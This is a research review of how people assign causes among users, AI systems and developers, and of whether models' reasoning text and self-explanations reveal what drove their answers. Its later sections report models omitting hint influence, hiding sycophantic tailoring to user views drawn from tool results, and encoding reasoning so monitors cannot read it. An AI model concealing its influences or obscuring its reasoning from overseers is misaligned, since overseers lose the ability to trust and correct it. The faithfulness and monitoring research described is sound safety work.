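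People also consider what would have happened otherwise. Stanford HAI's *Modeling How People Make Causal Judgments* (2021) describes simulations in which one billiard ball knocks another through a gate. If a brick had blocked the second ball's original path, people say the first ball caused it to go through. Without the brick, both balls move exactly as before, but most people would say the first ball wasn't the cause, because the second would have gone through anyway. This comparison is easy when there are few objects and their paths are visible, but someone reading a chatbot's answer can't similarly see what a different prompt would have produced.

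### Broken rules and the order of events

In this research, a factor can be "abnormal" because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, tested the effect of rules with a story about two colleagues, Alice and Zoe. Nobody at their company knows that the central computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. Alice and Zoe both log in, and the email goes out. When they logged in at the same time and neither broke a rule, 81.5 percent of participants said both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, about 40 percent said "both", and about 44 percent named the later one alone.

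A company rule had a much larger effect. In some versions, only Alice was allowed to log in during the morning, for a reason unrelated to emails: someone had to be free to answer the phone. When both women logged in at 9 am, 80.4 percent of participants named Zoe as the sole cause, and 62.7 percent did so even when she had logged in first. Yet the email would not have been sent without both logins. Similarly, people may name a prompt that breaches a provider's terms of use as the cause of a fault, even if a permitted prompt would also have triggered it.

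Participants were less likely to name anyone as the cause when the result was bad and nobody had broken a rule. When the simultaneous logins deleted important customer emails, 43.2 percent said neither woman had caused the result, compared with 11.1 percent for the harmless email.

The preference for later events depends on how the events are connected. Reuter and colleagues describe a family whose members each feed the same fish, unaware that the others have fed it, until it dies of overfeeding. In such cases people tend to name the last event as the cause. When each event triggers the next, as with falling dominoes, they tend to name the first. Sometimes an earlier event only creates an opportunity for a later one, as when a man lights a fire in a forest and the wind then spreads the smoke. If both events are physical, people name the later one, but if both are human actions, they name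 both.

A user's instruction followed by an AI's action could fit more than one of these patterns. If she orders a bank transfer and the AI makes it, her order triggered the action, as with the dominoes, and people should name her as the cause. If she only connects the AI to her email account and it later sends something embarrassing, she has created an opportunity. Whom people name should then depend on whether they see the AI as more like the wind or more like a person.

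*MoCa* (2023), which compares human judgements with those of language models, lists two other tendencies. People are more likely to name an action as the cause than a failure to act, and more likely to name a machine that malfunctions than one that works properly. Both tendencies should make people more likely to name an AI that visibly misbehaves and less likely to name a developer who left out a safety test.

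The focus of an account can also affect which cause people name. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people imagined how a fatal car accident might have been avoided. They tended to change something abnormal in the events that led to it. When the focus was on the teenage driver instead of the victim, they more often changed the teenager's actions. An incident report that follows an AI agent step by step may similarly lead readers to look for the cause in those steps.

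### Five experiments on a fictional bank hack

In five online experiments, researchers tested whether people see a user, an AI or a developer as the cause of harm. Participants from the UK and the US read that a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the resulting losses. They also rated how much each party was to blame, how far it could have foreseen the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without it. The ratings did not have to add up to 100.

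In the first experiment, 50 participants read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had worked out by itself that hacking was the best way. They rated the AI 80.4 as a cause and Brown 42.2. Later experiments varied how much Brown had specified and who else was involved.

| What the story described | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User set the goal and the method | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
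| User set only the goal | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| AI set both | 48.1 | 78.2 | – |
| User set both; developer knew of the danger | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| User set only the goal; developer skipped tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| User set both; AI described in two parts | 88.7 | model 51.8, tool 56.7 | – |
| User set only the goal; AI described in two parts | 25.0 | model 68.7, tool 78.4 | – |

The first three rows come from the second experiment. When Brown told the AI to infiltrate accounts at the bank, participants rated him as the main cause instead of the AI, although the AI still did all the hacking. They seem to have seen the AI as carrying out his intention when it followed explicit orders. Whether Brown asked for money made much less difference. In the third version, he only told the AI about his political ambitions and it set out to raise money by itself, but his rating hardly changed.

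The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI specified both goal and method, participants rated Brown at 84.4 and the AI at 56.3. When it specified only the goal, they rated him at 92.7 and the AI at 27.4. In each role, the human scored 13 to 26 points higher than the AI had scored for the same contribution. The researchers suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse an instruction. Some of the difference may also reflect participants' disbelief, because in the swapped story the AI wanted money for its own political campaign.

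A fourth experiment added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company's safety tests had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not tested the system properly. Participants rated the developer at about 80 in both versions. The developer's rating did not differ significantly from Brown's when he had set both the goal and the method, or from the AI's when he had set only the goal. So people can still see a party far from the outcome as a major cause if they are told it was negligent.

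The fifth experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated the tool as significantly more of a cause than the model only when Brown had set just the goal. This matches the usual tendency to see whoever acts last as more of a cause, and the researchers suggest that this tendency appears when both parties are of the same kind.

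Brown's rating also depended on who or what else was in the story. When he asked only for money, he scored 50.9 beside a single AI, 38.1 when the story also mentioned a negligent developer, and 25.0 when it split the AI into a model and a tool. His request was the same each time, and the developer version added that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, which should have raised his rating. There was no such drop when he had specified the method. An incident report that lists the model, its tools and its search system separately may similarly make the user's prompt look less important than a report that just says "the AI".

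Participants' ratings of what would have happened otherwise, the closest thing in these experiments to a counterfactual edit, did not track their ratings of cause. When Brown had set both goal and method, participants in the second experiment rated the chance of the losses at 24 out of 100 without him and 22 without the AI. They thought the two about equally necessary, yet rated him 20 points higher as a cause. In the version with the reckless developer, they named Brown as the main cause even though they thought his absence least likely to prevent the losses. They rated the chance of the losses at 59 without him and 24 without the AI, but rated him at 85.7 as a cause and the AI at 54.3. Perhaps they reasoned that some other user would have misused such a system sooner or later.

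### Why other studies disagree

Findings on other machines differ on whether people blame an AI more or less than a human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two findings about cars. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. For bail decisions, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that people assigned similar levels of blame and causal responsibility to AI and human decision-makers.

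Some of the disagreement probably comes from who else people can blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) covers AI systems that help with hiring. When the system explained a decision in a discriminatory way, participants blamed its developer and user more, but did not blame the system more. Those who mentioned the developer or user when justifying their ratings tended to blame the system less.

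Nguyen and colleagues had 199 mock jurors each read two cases of harm involving generative AI and divide 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In one case, three jurors had first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's 15 percent to the company, and another spread it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, and lowered the company's to 30.

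In 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they assigned noticeably more fault to the victim or the user once the AI was no longer an option. Some of that increase would result from simply scaling up the remaining shares to total 100 percent. After adjusting for this, the figure was 27 percent. Jurors who blame "the AI" therefore do not all mean the company behind it, and they may answer differently when they can blame only people than when they can also blame the AI.

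Another possible explanation is that people differ in how much of a mind they see in a machine. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work in which people blamed a human-like robot for failure more than a machine-like one. It also describes a study in which people thought agents with a greater capacity to plan and act deserved more punishment for causing a death. Mock jurors showed little sign of this pattern. The fault they assigned to the AI had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much planning ability they saw in the AI systems they used, and 0.11 with how much feeling they saw in them. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

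In Kawai and colleagues' experiment, people who saw more capacity in a robot tended to blame it less. Forty-eight people in Japan played a money game against a human, a small robot and a computer, ten rounds with each. In each round, both players chose either to ask for more or to give way. If one asked and the other gave way, the one who asked won 100 yen and the other won 20. If both asked, each lost 10, and if both gave way, neither won anything. Unknown to the participants, every partner asked six times and gave way four times in random order. The researchers had falsely told participants that past players earned 500 yen on average, and everyone earned less than that.

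Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they and their partner had caused the shortfall. On average, they gave the human partner 4.08, and the robot and the computer 3.42 each. They rated themselves at 4.13 after playing with the human and 4.67 after playing with the robot. The difference between the robot and the human was significant when the researchers compared partner and self ratings directly, but an overall test across all three partners was not significant. Participants who thought the robot was more capable of planning tended to see it as less of a cause relative to themselves, with a correlation of −0.40. The students who used Copilot similarly assumed that a better prompt would have worked.

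The payoffs show how wrong such self-blame can be. A participant who guessed all ten of her partner's choices correctly would have earned 520 yen, and one wrong guess would have left her with at most 490. A participant who could not guess did best by asking for more every time, which earned 340 yen. The shortfall therefore depended mostly on the invented average of 500 yen, which the questionnaire did not offer as a cause.

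### Weighing known causes and finding unknown ones

Kawai and colleagues' participants had to work out the cause themselves, whereas the bank stories began with "Investigations confirmed" and stated that Brown's request had triggered the breach. Konuk and colleagues distinguish causal selection, which ranks causes that people already know about, from causal inference, which finds out what the causes are. Brown's rating of 82.0 shows how heavily people weigh an explicit criminal instruction once they know that it led to the hack, but not whether they would have found that instruction in a long log that also contained a system prompt, web pages and the results of other programs.

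An auditor has to run experiments to find the drivers and then choose which of them to report, because a list that included everything down to the electricity supply would not be useful. If she chooses first, she may test only the factor that looks rare, breaks a rule or comes last. Reuter and colleagues' participants were ready to name a rule-breaker as the cause even when the rule had no connection with the result. She can still report more than one factor. In two experiments, Konuk and colleagues found that people assess a combination of factors as a candidate cause in its own right, rather than just adding up their opinions of each factor. Readers should therefore be able to understand a report that names the clean-up request together with the deletion setting.

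Naming "the agent" as the cause can end an investigation too early. In a case about lost business data, one mock juror assigned the AI 65 percent of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone. That judgement of fault may be defensible, but it does not explain why the system deleted data in that session and not in others, and it is little help in predicting what the system would do with a different prompt.

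If the bank hack were real, an auditor could test counterfactual edits in an isolated copy of the system. She might drop the word "quickly", withdraw access to banking software, or replace the request for money with another open-ended goal. If the system kept breaking into computers whatever the goal, she would examine the system prompt, the permissions or the model's training instead of Brown's wording. If it stopped only when she removed a web page it had read along the way, then that page helped drive the hack. Participants in the bank experiments could not have named such a page, because their stories did not mention one.

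## Reading a model's reasoning text for causes

Many language models now write step-by-step text before they answer, which researchers call reasoning text or chain of thought. The system's log often includes this text, and anyone who wants to know what drove the answer can read it. A typical passage restates the problem, picks out a fact, calculates something, then continues with "wait" and a correction. It resembles the working that a careful student shows in an exam. When a student writes down a number and then a sentence that uses it, the number usually explains the sentence, and Levy and colleagues suggest that people read a model's text the same way.

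Reasoning text also affects a model's output, which makes it more tempting to read it for causes. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an early sentence of the reasoning text can drive a later sentence or the final answer, just as a sentence in the prompt can. Models also get more answers right when they write reasoning text.

*State over Tokens* (2025), a later paper by Levy and three colleagues, compares a model's reasoning text to a store of intermediate results and describes two mistakes that make it look like an explanation. Readers assume the text is complete, although the model only has to write down what the next steps require. They also assume the words affect the model as they would a person, although a sentence's effect on the model may have little to do with its ordinary meaning.

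Users of the best-known chatbots rarely see the model's full reasoning text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead. Most of the experiments therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose reasoning researchers can read in full.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

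Levy and colleagues tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence drove a later one. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math questions. Their deletion test counts an earlier sentence as a cause of a target sentence if deleting it alone changes the target's meaning. They tested every earlier sentence except the one just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again if it were deleted.

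The results served as the answer key for 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning text up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences, only one of which was a cause. As a hint, participants also saw how the new sentence began. Eighty people with university degrees spent about an hour on the test, and the better scorers earned a bonus.

Participants answered 29.0 percent of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent and the worst 12 percent. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics did no better than the rest, and neither did people who used AI more often. The median time per question was 44 seconds, and spending longer did not help.

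Only the model that had written the text made a clear difference. Participants scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9 percent on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Because all 80 people answered the same 50 questions, these averages are precise for those questions, but another 50 might have given noticeably different averages.

People often agreed, with at least half choosing the same sentence on 25 of the questions. That sentence was correct on 10 of those 25 questions, or 40 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 42 percent, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 produces that figure.) Random guessing would do at least as well about 7 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that a widely shared reading is better than a guess.

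### What the deletion test measures

In one question, the model has to calculate the total time Carla needs to download a large file when her computer restarts 40 percent of the way through and she has to begin again. The target sentence raises the question of whether she loses all her earlier progress. One of the four options restates the interruption and mentions that she has to start from the beginning. Another is "First, let me break down the problem into parts." At least half of the participants chose the restatement, but the correct answer was the sentence about breaking the problem down. Without that sentence, the model wrote "Let me break it down step by step" at that point and started on the calculation instead of raising the question of lost progress.

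The participants who chose the restatement made a reasonable choice. The target sentence is about having to start again, and the model presumably took that fact from the problem or its restatement. Deleting the restatement did not change the target's meaning, probably because the problem still contained the fact. Deleting the sentence about breaking the problem down changed what the model did next, because it had not yet stated a plan. So the test may measure what made the model write a sentence at that point, while readers judge where the sentence's content came from. This explanation is inferred from the test's design, and confirming or rejecting it would take an experiment in which readers answer the two questions separately.

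Some of the changes that counted were small. In a question about a dance class, the target sentence was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." When Levy and colleagues deleted "Let me calculate 25% of 16", the model instead began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", the same calculation done another way. In a question about the price of glasses, the model reached a total and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When they deleted its opening words, "Okay, let's see", it went straight to its conclusion. The models ran at temperature 0, so if checking and concluding were almost equally probable, a trivial deletion could have changed which one the model did. Repeated runs at a higher temperature would show whether those opening words changed the chance of a check by 2 percentage points or by 80.

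In other questions the test found a dependency that makes sense. In one text, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, Seattle has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence with the ratio, but the right answer was the sentence with Seattle's 20 sheep. Deleting the ratio sentence made no difference, probably because the model had repeated the ratio just before the target. A reader who watched for repetition could have worked out the right answer.

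The answer to the download question may also point to something readers really do overlook. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures a sentence's effect by having the model rewrite everything after it, concludes that sentences that organise the work steer the rest of the text. People looking for causes may well look for facts, and so may miss a sentence about breaking a problem into parts because it contains no facts.

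Three other features of the study limit what the scores show. Both models solved every problem, so the final answers probably did not depend on any one sentence. Each question counted only one of four sentences as the cause, though sentences outside the four could have mattered too. And participants did not try the same task on reasoning written by people. It might be just as hard to predict how a student would have continued if one sentence of her reasoning had been missing, so the low scores alone are not enough to show that Levy and colleagues are right to conclude that models use language in a foreign way.

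### Measuring a step's effect on the final answer

Someone reading for causes usually cares more about what influenced the answer than about what influenced the next sentence. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered whole reasoning texts by cutting them short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing them, to see whether the answer changed. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), how much the answer depended on the text varied substantially from task to task.

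Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured single steps. They stopped the text after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The effect of a step, which they call its advantage, is a difference between two probabilities:

*effect of a step = P(original answer | text including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)*

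In one competition geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences questioning whether it had made a mistake, and they look equally important to a reader. The first was about the problem's setup, and the model's chance of reaching its correct final answer did not change. The second was about the coordinates of point A, where the model then found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52 to about 94 percent.

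Du and colleagues then had other language models read the texts and pick out the steps that mattered, meaning those that shifted the probability by more than 10 points. Such steps are rare, making up 1.8 percent of the total in the main test. Models that only read the text and gave a rating did poorly, though larger ones did better. Models trained for the task did well when the final answer was wrong. In those texts, 55 to 60 percent of the steps they ranked in the top half-percent mattered, which is about as accurate as the noise in the measurements allows. When the final answer was right, only 8 to 16 percent did, against a possible 72. The trained models may have done well on wrong answers partly because the decisive step was often the one that announced the answer, which is easy to spot.

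This study is the closest follow-up to the experiment with people, and it avoids two of that experiment's weaknesses by measuring the size of the effect on the answer and including hard problems. Reasoning texts for the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one step that mattered, while fewer of those for GSM8K did. This is consistent with the concern that answers to school mathematics problems depend too little on the reasoning text. However, the study used language models as readers, so it provides no direct evidence about human readers.

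The measure can give a step a score of about zero even if the answer cannot be reached without it. This happens when the model would have made a certain calculation in nearly every run, so writing it down hardly changes the probability of the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that deleting a sentence once can also understate how much its idea matters, because models often regenerate the idea later in the text. The paper addresses this by removing the idea each time it comes back.

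### Drivers that never appear in the text

A reader who understood every connection within the text would still miss a driver that the text leaves out. Researchers use the planted-cue test to find such omissions. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" (Hase and Potts, 2026, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*). If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint was a driver, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions it.

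Miles Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in 2023. As Young recounts, they found that suggested answers and similar cues swayed models on a range of tasks, but the reasoning text left out the cues and gave other reasons. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The texts that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so a text's length does not show that it reports what influenced the answer.

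Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The share of influenced answers whose text acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied by kind of hint, with a low of 35.5 percent. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and its text acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

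These rates are less exact than they look. In earlier work, Young scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A single changed answer also does not prove that the hint changed it, because answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0. A chance switch to the hinted option would count as an influence that the text concealed.

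Young also searched each response's reasoning text and final answer for keywords acknowledging the hint. These appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. A keyword can appear without any admission that the hint influenced the answer, so the first figure probably overstates how often the reasoning texts contain one. Even so, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the references to the hint.

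### Hints that arrive through tools

Most planted hints sit in the user's message, but an assistant that reads email and searches files can pick up cues there too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source matters. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model sees material showing that the user is liberal or conservative, and the study checks whether it slants its answer to suit her. The material appears either in her message or in the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both. It is either a plain summary of her views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer them.

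Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning text had to record a decision to tailor the answer. They combined this with how often answers took the user's side:

*unreported influence = share of answers on the user's side × (1 − share of those whose text records the decision)*

If half of the answers agreed with her and 40 percent of the reasoning texts for those answers recorded the decision, the influence would go unreported in 30 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6).

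All 15 models, including large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool or when they had to infer the user's views. Unreported influence was 3 to 21 points higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models but widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because unreported influence from the user's message increased.

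The absolute levels call for some caution because some of the cue's apparent influence may be coincidence. Each issue had two sides, and between 43 and 58 percent of answers took the user's side. A model that ignored the cue and picked a side would agree with the user about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk, but did not eliminate it, by counting only cases in which the model had given no firm view without the cue.

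Tool results make up much of what an agent receives, so an auditor investigating an agent would care about their influence on its output. If an email in the user's files slanted a recommendation, the user would not know that the assistant had read it, and the reasoning text would be less likely to mention its effect than if the user had stated the view herself. Young worked only with open-weight models, as did Gema and colleagues, so their rates may not hold for the leading closed models.

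### Omissions without a planted hint

Researchers can look for the same failure in ordinary prompts by asking one question in two forms. "Is A less than B?" and "Is B greater than A?" must have the same answer. If a model answers yes to one and no to the other, and argues plausibly each time, the form of the question helped determine the answer, but neither reasoning text shows this. Hase and Potts list this reversal among the natural changes that Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tried in 2025. According to Young, that work also found unfaithful reasoning text in ordinary use.

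A reasoning text can also mislead by presenting a settled answer as an open question. Du and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Du and colleagues' own experiments show that a hint can have this effect. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 100 stories whose authors, most people thought, had behaved badly, and asked for a verdict. Without a hint, 58 percent of the reasoning texts contained at least one step that shifted the probability of the verdict. With a hint that the author had done nothing wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of the texts contained such a step. In the rest, no step made a measurable difference, even if it mentioned the hint, because the hint had nearly decided the verdict before the text began.

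When the same small model ran in its thinking mode, in which it writes at length before answering, 61 percent of its answers to mathematics problems were already more likely than not to come out right at the first step, compared with 24 percent without that mode. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each of their reruns let the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so the result shows that the model could reliably reach the answer by reasoning, not whether it could have done so without reasoning.

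### Training models to report what influenced them

If reasoning text leaves out inputs that drove the output, a developer might train the model to include them. Hase and Potts tried this by rewarding texts that help an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs, a property called counterfactual simulatability. They prepared pairs of prompts, such as a question with a hint and the same question without it, and ran the model on both. A second model, the simulator, then saw the first prompt with its reasoning text and answer and tried to predict the answer to the other prompt. If it predicted correctly, the text counted as faithful. If not, the first model rewrote the text until the simulator succeeded or ten attempts had failed. Training then made texts like the faithful ones more probable and texts like the unfaithful ones less so.

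A trained model could follow the Stanford professor's hint as often as before, provided its text made this clear, because the aim was not to stop models from deferring to hints. The model also had to avoid claiming an influence the hint did not have, since that would mislead the simulator too.

The training raised scores by 35 points for planted hints but only by 2 points for general questions. The two figures use different scales. For general questions the score is the percentage of correct predictions. For hints it is the geometric mean of two rates:

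*score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)*

A simulator that wrongly flagged no answers would score 50 if it detected 25 percent of the influenced ones, and about 85 if it detected 72 percent. A 35-point rise in the score can therefore come from a 47-point rise in the detection rate, and it does not mean that 35 more predictions in every hundred were right.

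The contrast with the general questions matters, even allowing for the scales, because those questions are closer to ordinary use, where nobody has planted the input that drives the answer or knows what kind of input it is. The questions covered related cases, for instance by replacing a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases or "most" with "least". Hase and Potts kept only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator had to learn from the reasoning text. The training also did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer, so a model that has learned to report "the professor recommended C" has not necessarily learned to report "the professor warned against B".

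### How much the text still tells a reader

Researchers draw different conclusions from these omissions. In *Unreliable narrators*, an article for the Canadian research institute Amii, Fyshe takes the strict view that nobody should use reasoning text to ensure safety, or even rely on it to debug performance problems.

The main reply is that planted hints are a special case. A hint gives the model an answer, so it doesn't need to work anything out in writing. When a model can't solve a problem without writing, whatever determines the answer has to pass through the text at some point. Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and others, who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. In the geometry problem, for example, the model found its sign error in the text, where anyone could read it. But people may not always be able to read the reasoning in the text.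 Young cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded their reasoning so that human readers couldn't understand it.

Anthropic tested a version of the same idea by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems. The researchers had noticed that models seldom used the unfaithful texts to reach their answers, and guessed that harder tasks would make models depend on the text and so mention hints more often. By Young's account, the improvement was modest and then levelled off, so the text was still not a full record of what influenced the answer.

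A weaker claim is that reasoning text can help catch bad behaviour even if it is incomplete. Gema and colleagues measured how much it helps a monitor, which is another language model, spot answers slanted to please the user. They scored the monitor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A strong monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 0.71 to 0.73 with the text. The text added only 0.01 to 0.02 to its score when the cue was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the cue came from a tool. An older and weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. So the text contained some useful information, but the strong monitor did almost as well with only the conversation and the answer.

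There is a better case for using reasoning text to find mistakes than to find hidden influences. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of 50 people, participants detected and located errors better with simple step-by-step text than with the formats they preferred. The preferred formats also led participants to flag correct reasoning as wrong, and to show high trust but little willingness to check.

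Palod and colleagues gave people eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. They write in their abstract that reasoning text makes people accept more answers whether or not they are right, but in their figures the increase is mostly in right answers. People who saw the reasoning text accepted 76 percent of the right answers, compared with 61 percent among those who saw only the answer. Judging from the figures, acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, from about 53 to about 55 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8 to 60.4 percent, but with 25 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Participants rated reasoning text and its summaries the least helpful of all the material in the study for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

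## Asking the model why it answered as it did

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to explain it. The model's reply, which researchers call a self-explanation, is usually fluent and points to particular parts of her input, so it seems to identify what drove the output. The model writes this explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. The explanation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may only give a good reason someone could have for that answer, which another model could have written equally well.

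Asking for reasons also changes the input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites findings that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. An auditor who asks for an answer and its reasons in one prompt may therefore get a different answer from the one the user saw.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Planted hints offer a partial check on whether a self-explanation is faithful, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hints become less useful as models get harder to sway. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) instead measures counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to other questions. The idea is older, but this paper was the first to apply it to free-form prose explanations.

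In one example, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. Someone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how the model would behave.

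Chen and colleagues asked readers to predict a model's answers to related questions from its explanation, whenever the explanation implied an answer. Precision was the share of these predictions that matched the model's actual answers. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, it was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers had models write explanations for the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent.

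People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (about 0.38). More convincing explanations were no more useful for predicting the model's behavior. Developers who train models on human approval may therefore get explanations that people like more but that predict the model's behavior no better.

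Precision does not separate what the explanation added from what a reader could have predicted anyway, so later studies have the observer predict twice. She first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. She then sees the same material with the model's explanation added. The researchers run the model on the changed question to score both predictions:

*gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it*

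Mayne and colleagues credit this subtraction to work by Peter Hase and others in 2020. They also divide the gain by the room for improvement, which is the same correction that Cheng's causal power makes to ΔP:

*normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)*

If an observer is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the explanation removes a third of her errors. A negative share means the explanation misled her.

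The result depends on which changed questions the researchers choose. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. A reader could not use that explanation to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation does not mention dollar bills, so a wrong prediction would not count against it.

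### Twenty-eight people predicting GPT-4

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the two-step test with 28 volunteers. In each trial, the volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", which was GPT-4, and predicted how the robot would answer a follow-up question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it, each time rating their confidence from 1 to 5 and writing down their reasons. GPT-4 wrote some of the explanations as reasoning before it answered and others as justifications afterwards.

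Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The researchers had made the follow-up questions in seven ways, with 100 predictions for each:

| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
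| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| A word such as "all" changed to "some" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |

Across all the rows, 15 more predictions out of 700 were correct with explanations, an improvement of about 2.1 points. (The rows average 63.6 percent with explanations, slightly above the paper's overall figure.) If the two sets of predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the whole improvement could be chance. The largest change in the table, 6 points, is also about the size of its standard error.

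The abstract says that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. For people, the table shows five small increases, one tie and one decrease, and the body of the paper more accurately calls the improvements "modest and uneven". Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Some of that rise may have come from seeing each question a second time, and a comparison group that saw each question twice without an explanation would show how much.

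The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped them predict the model's answer to a follow-up question when it stated a criterion that also applied to that question. One explanation said that school lunch programmes serve eligible students, and a volunteer used this to work out what the model would say about whether lunch is guaranteed. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they had not addressed. When this happened in a question about buying a Boeing 737, one volunteer wrote that they weren't sure whether the model would still give the same answer.

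Some explanations led participants to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded from it that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison was plausible and relevant, but it did not determine the model's answer to the follow-up question. The participant could not tell this from the explanation, because a detail that did drive the answer would read the same way.

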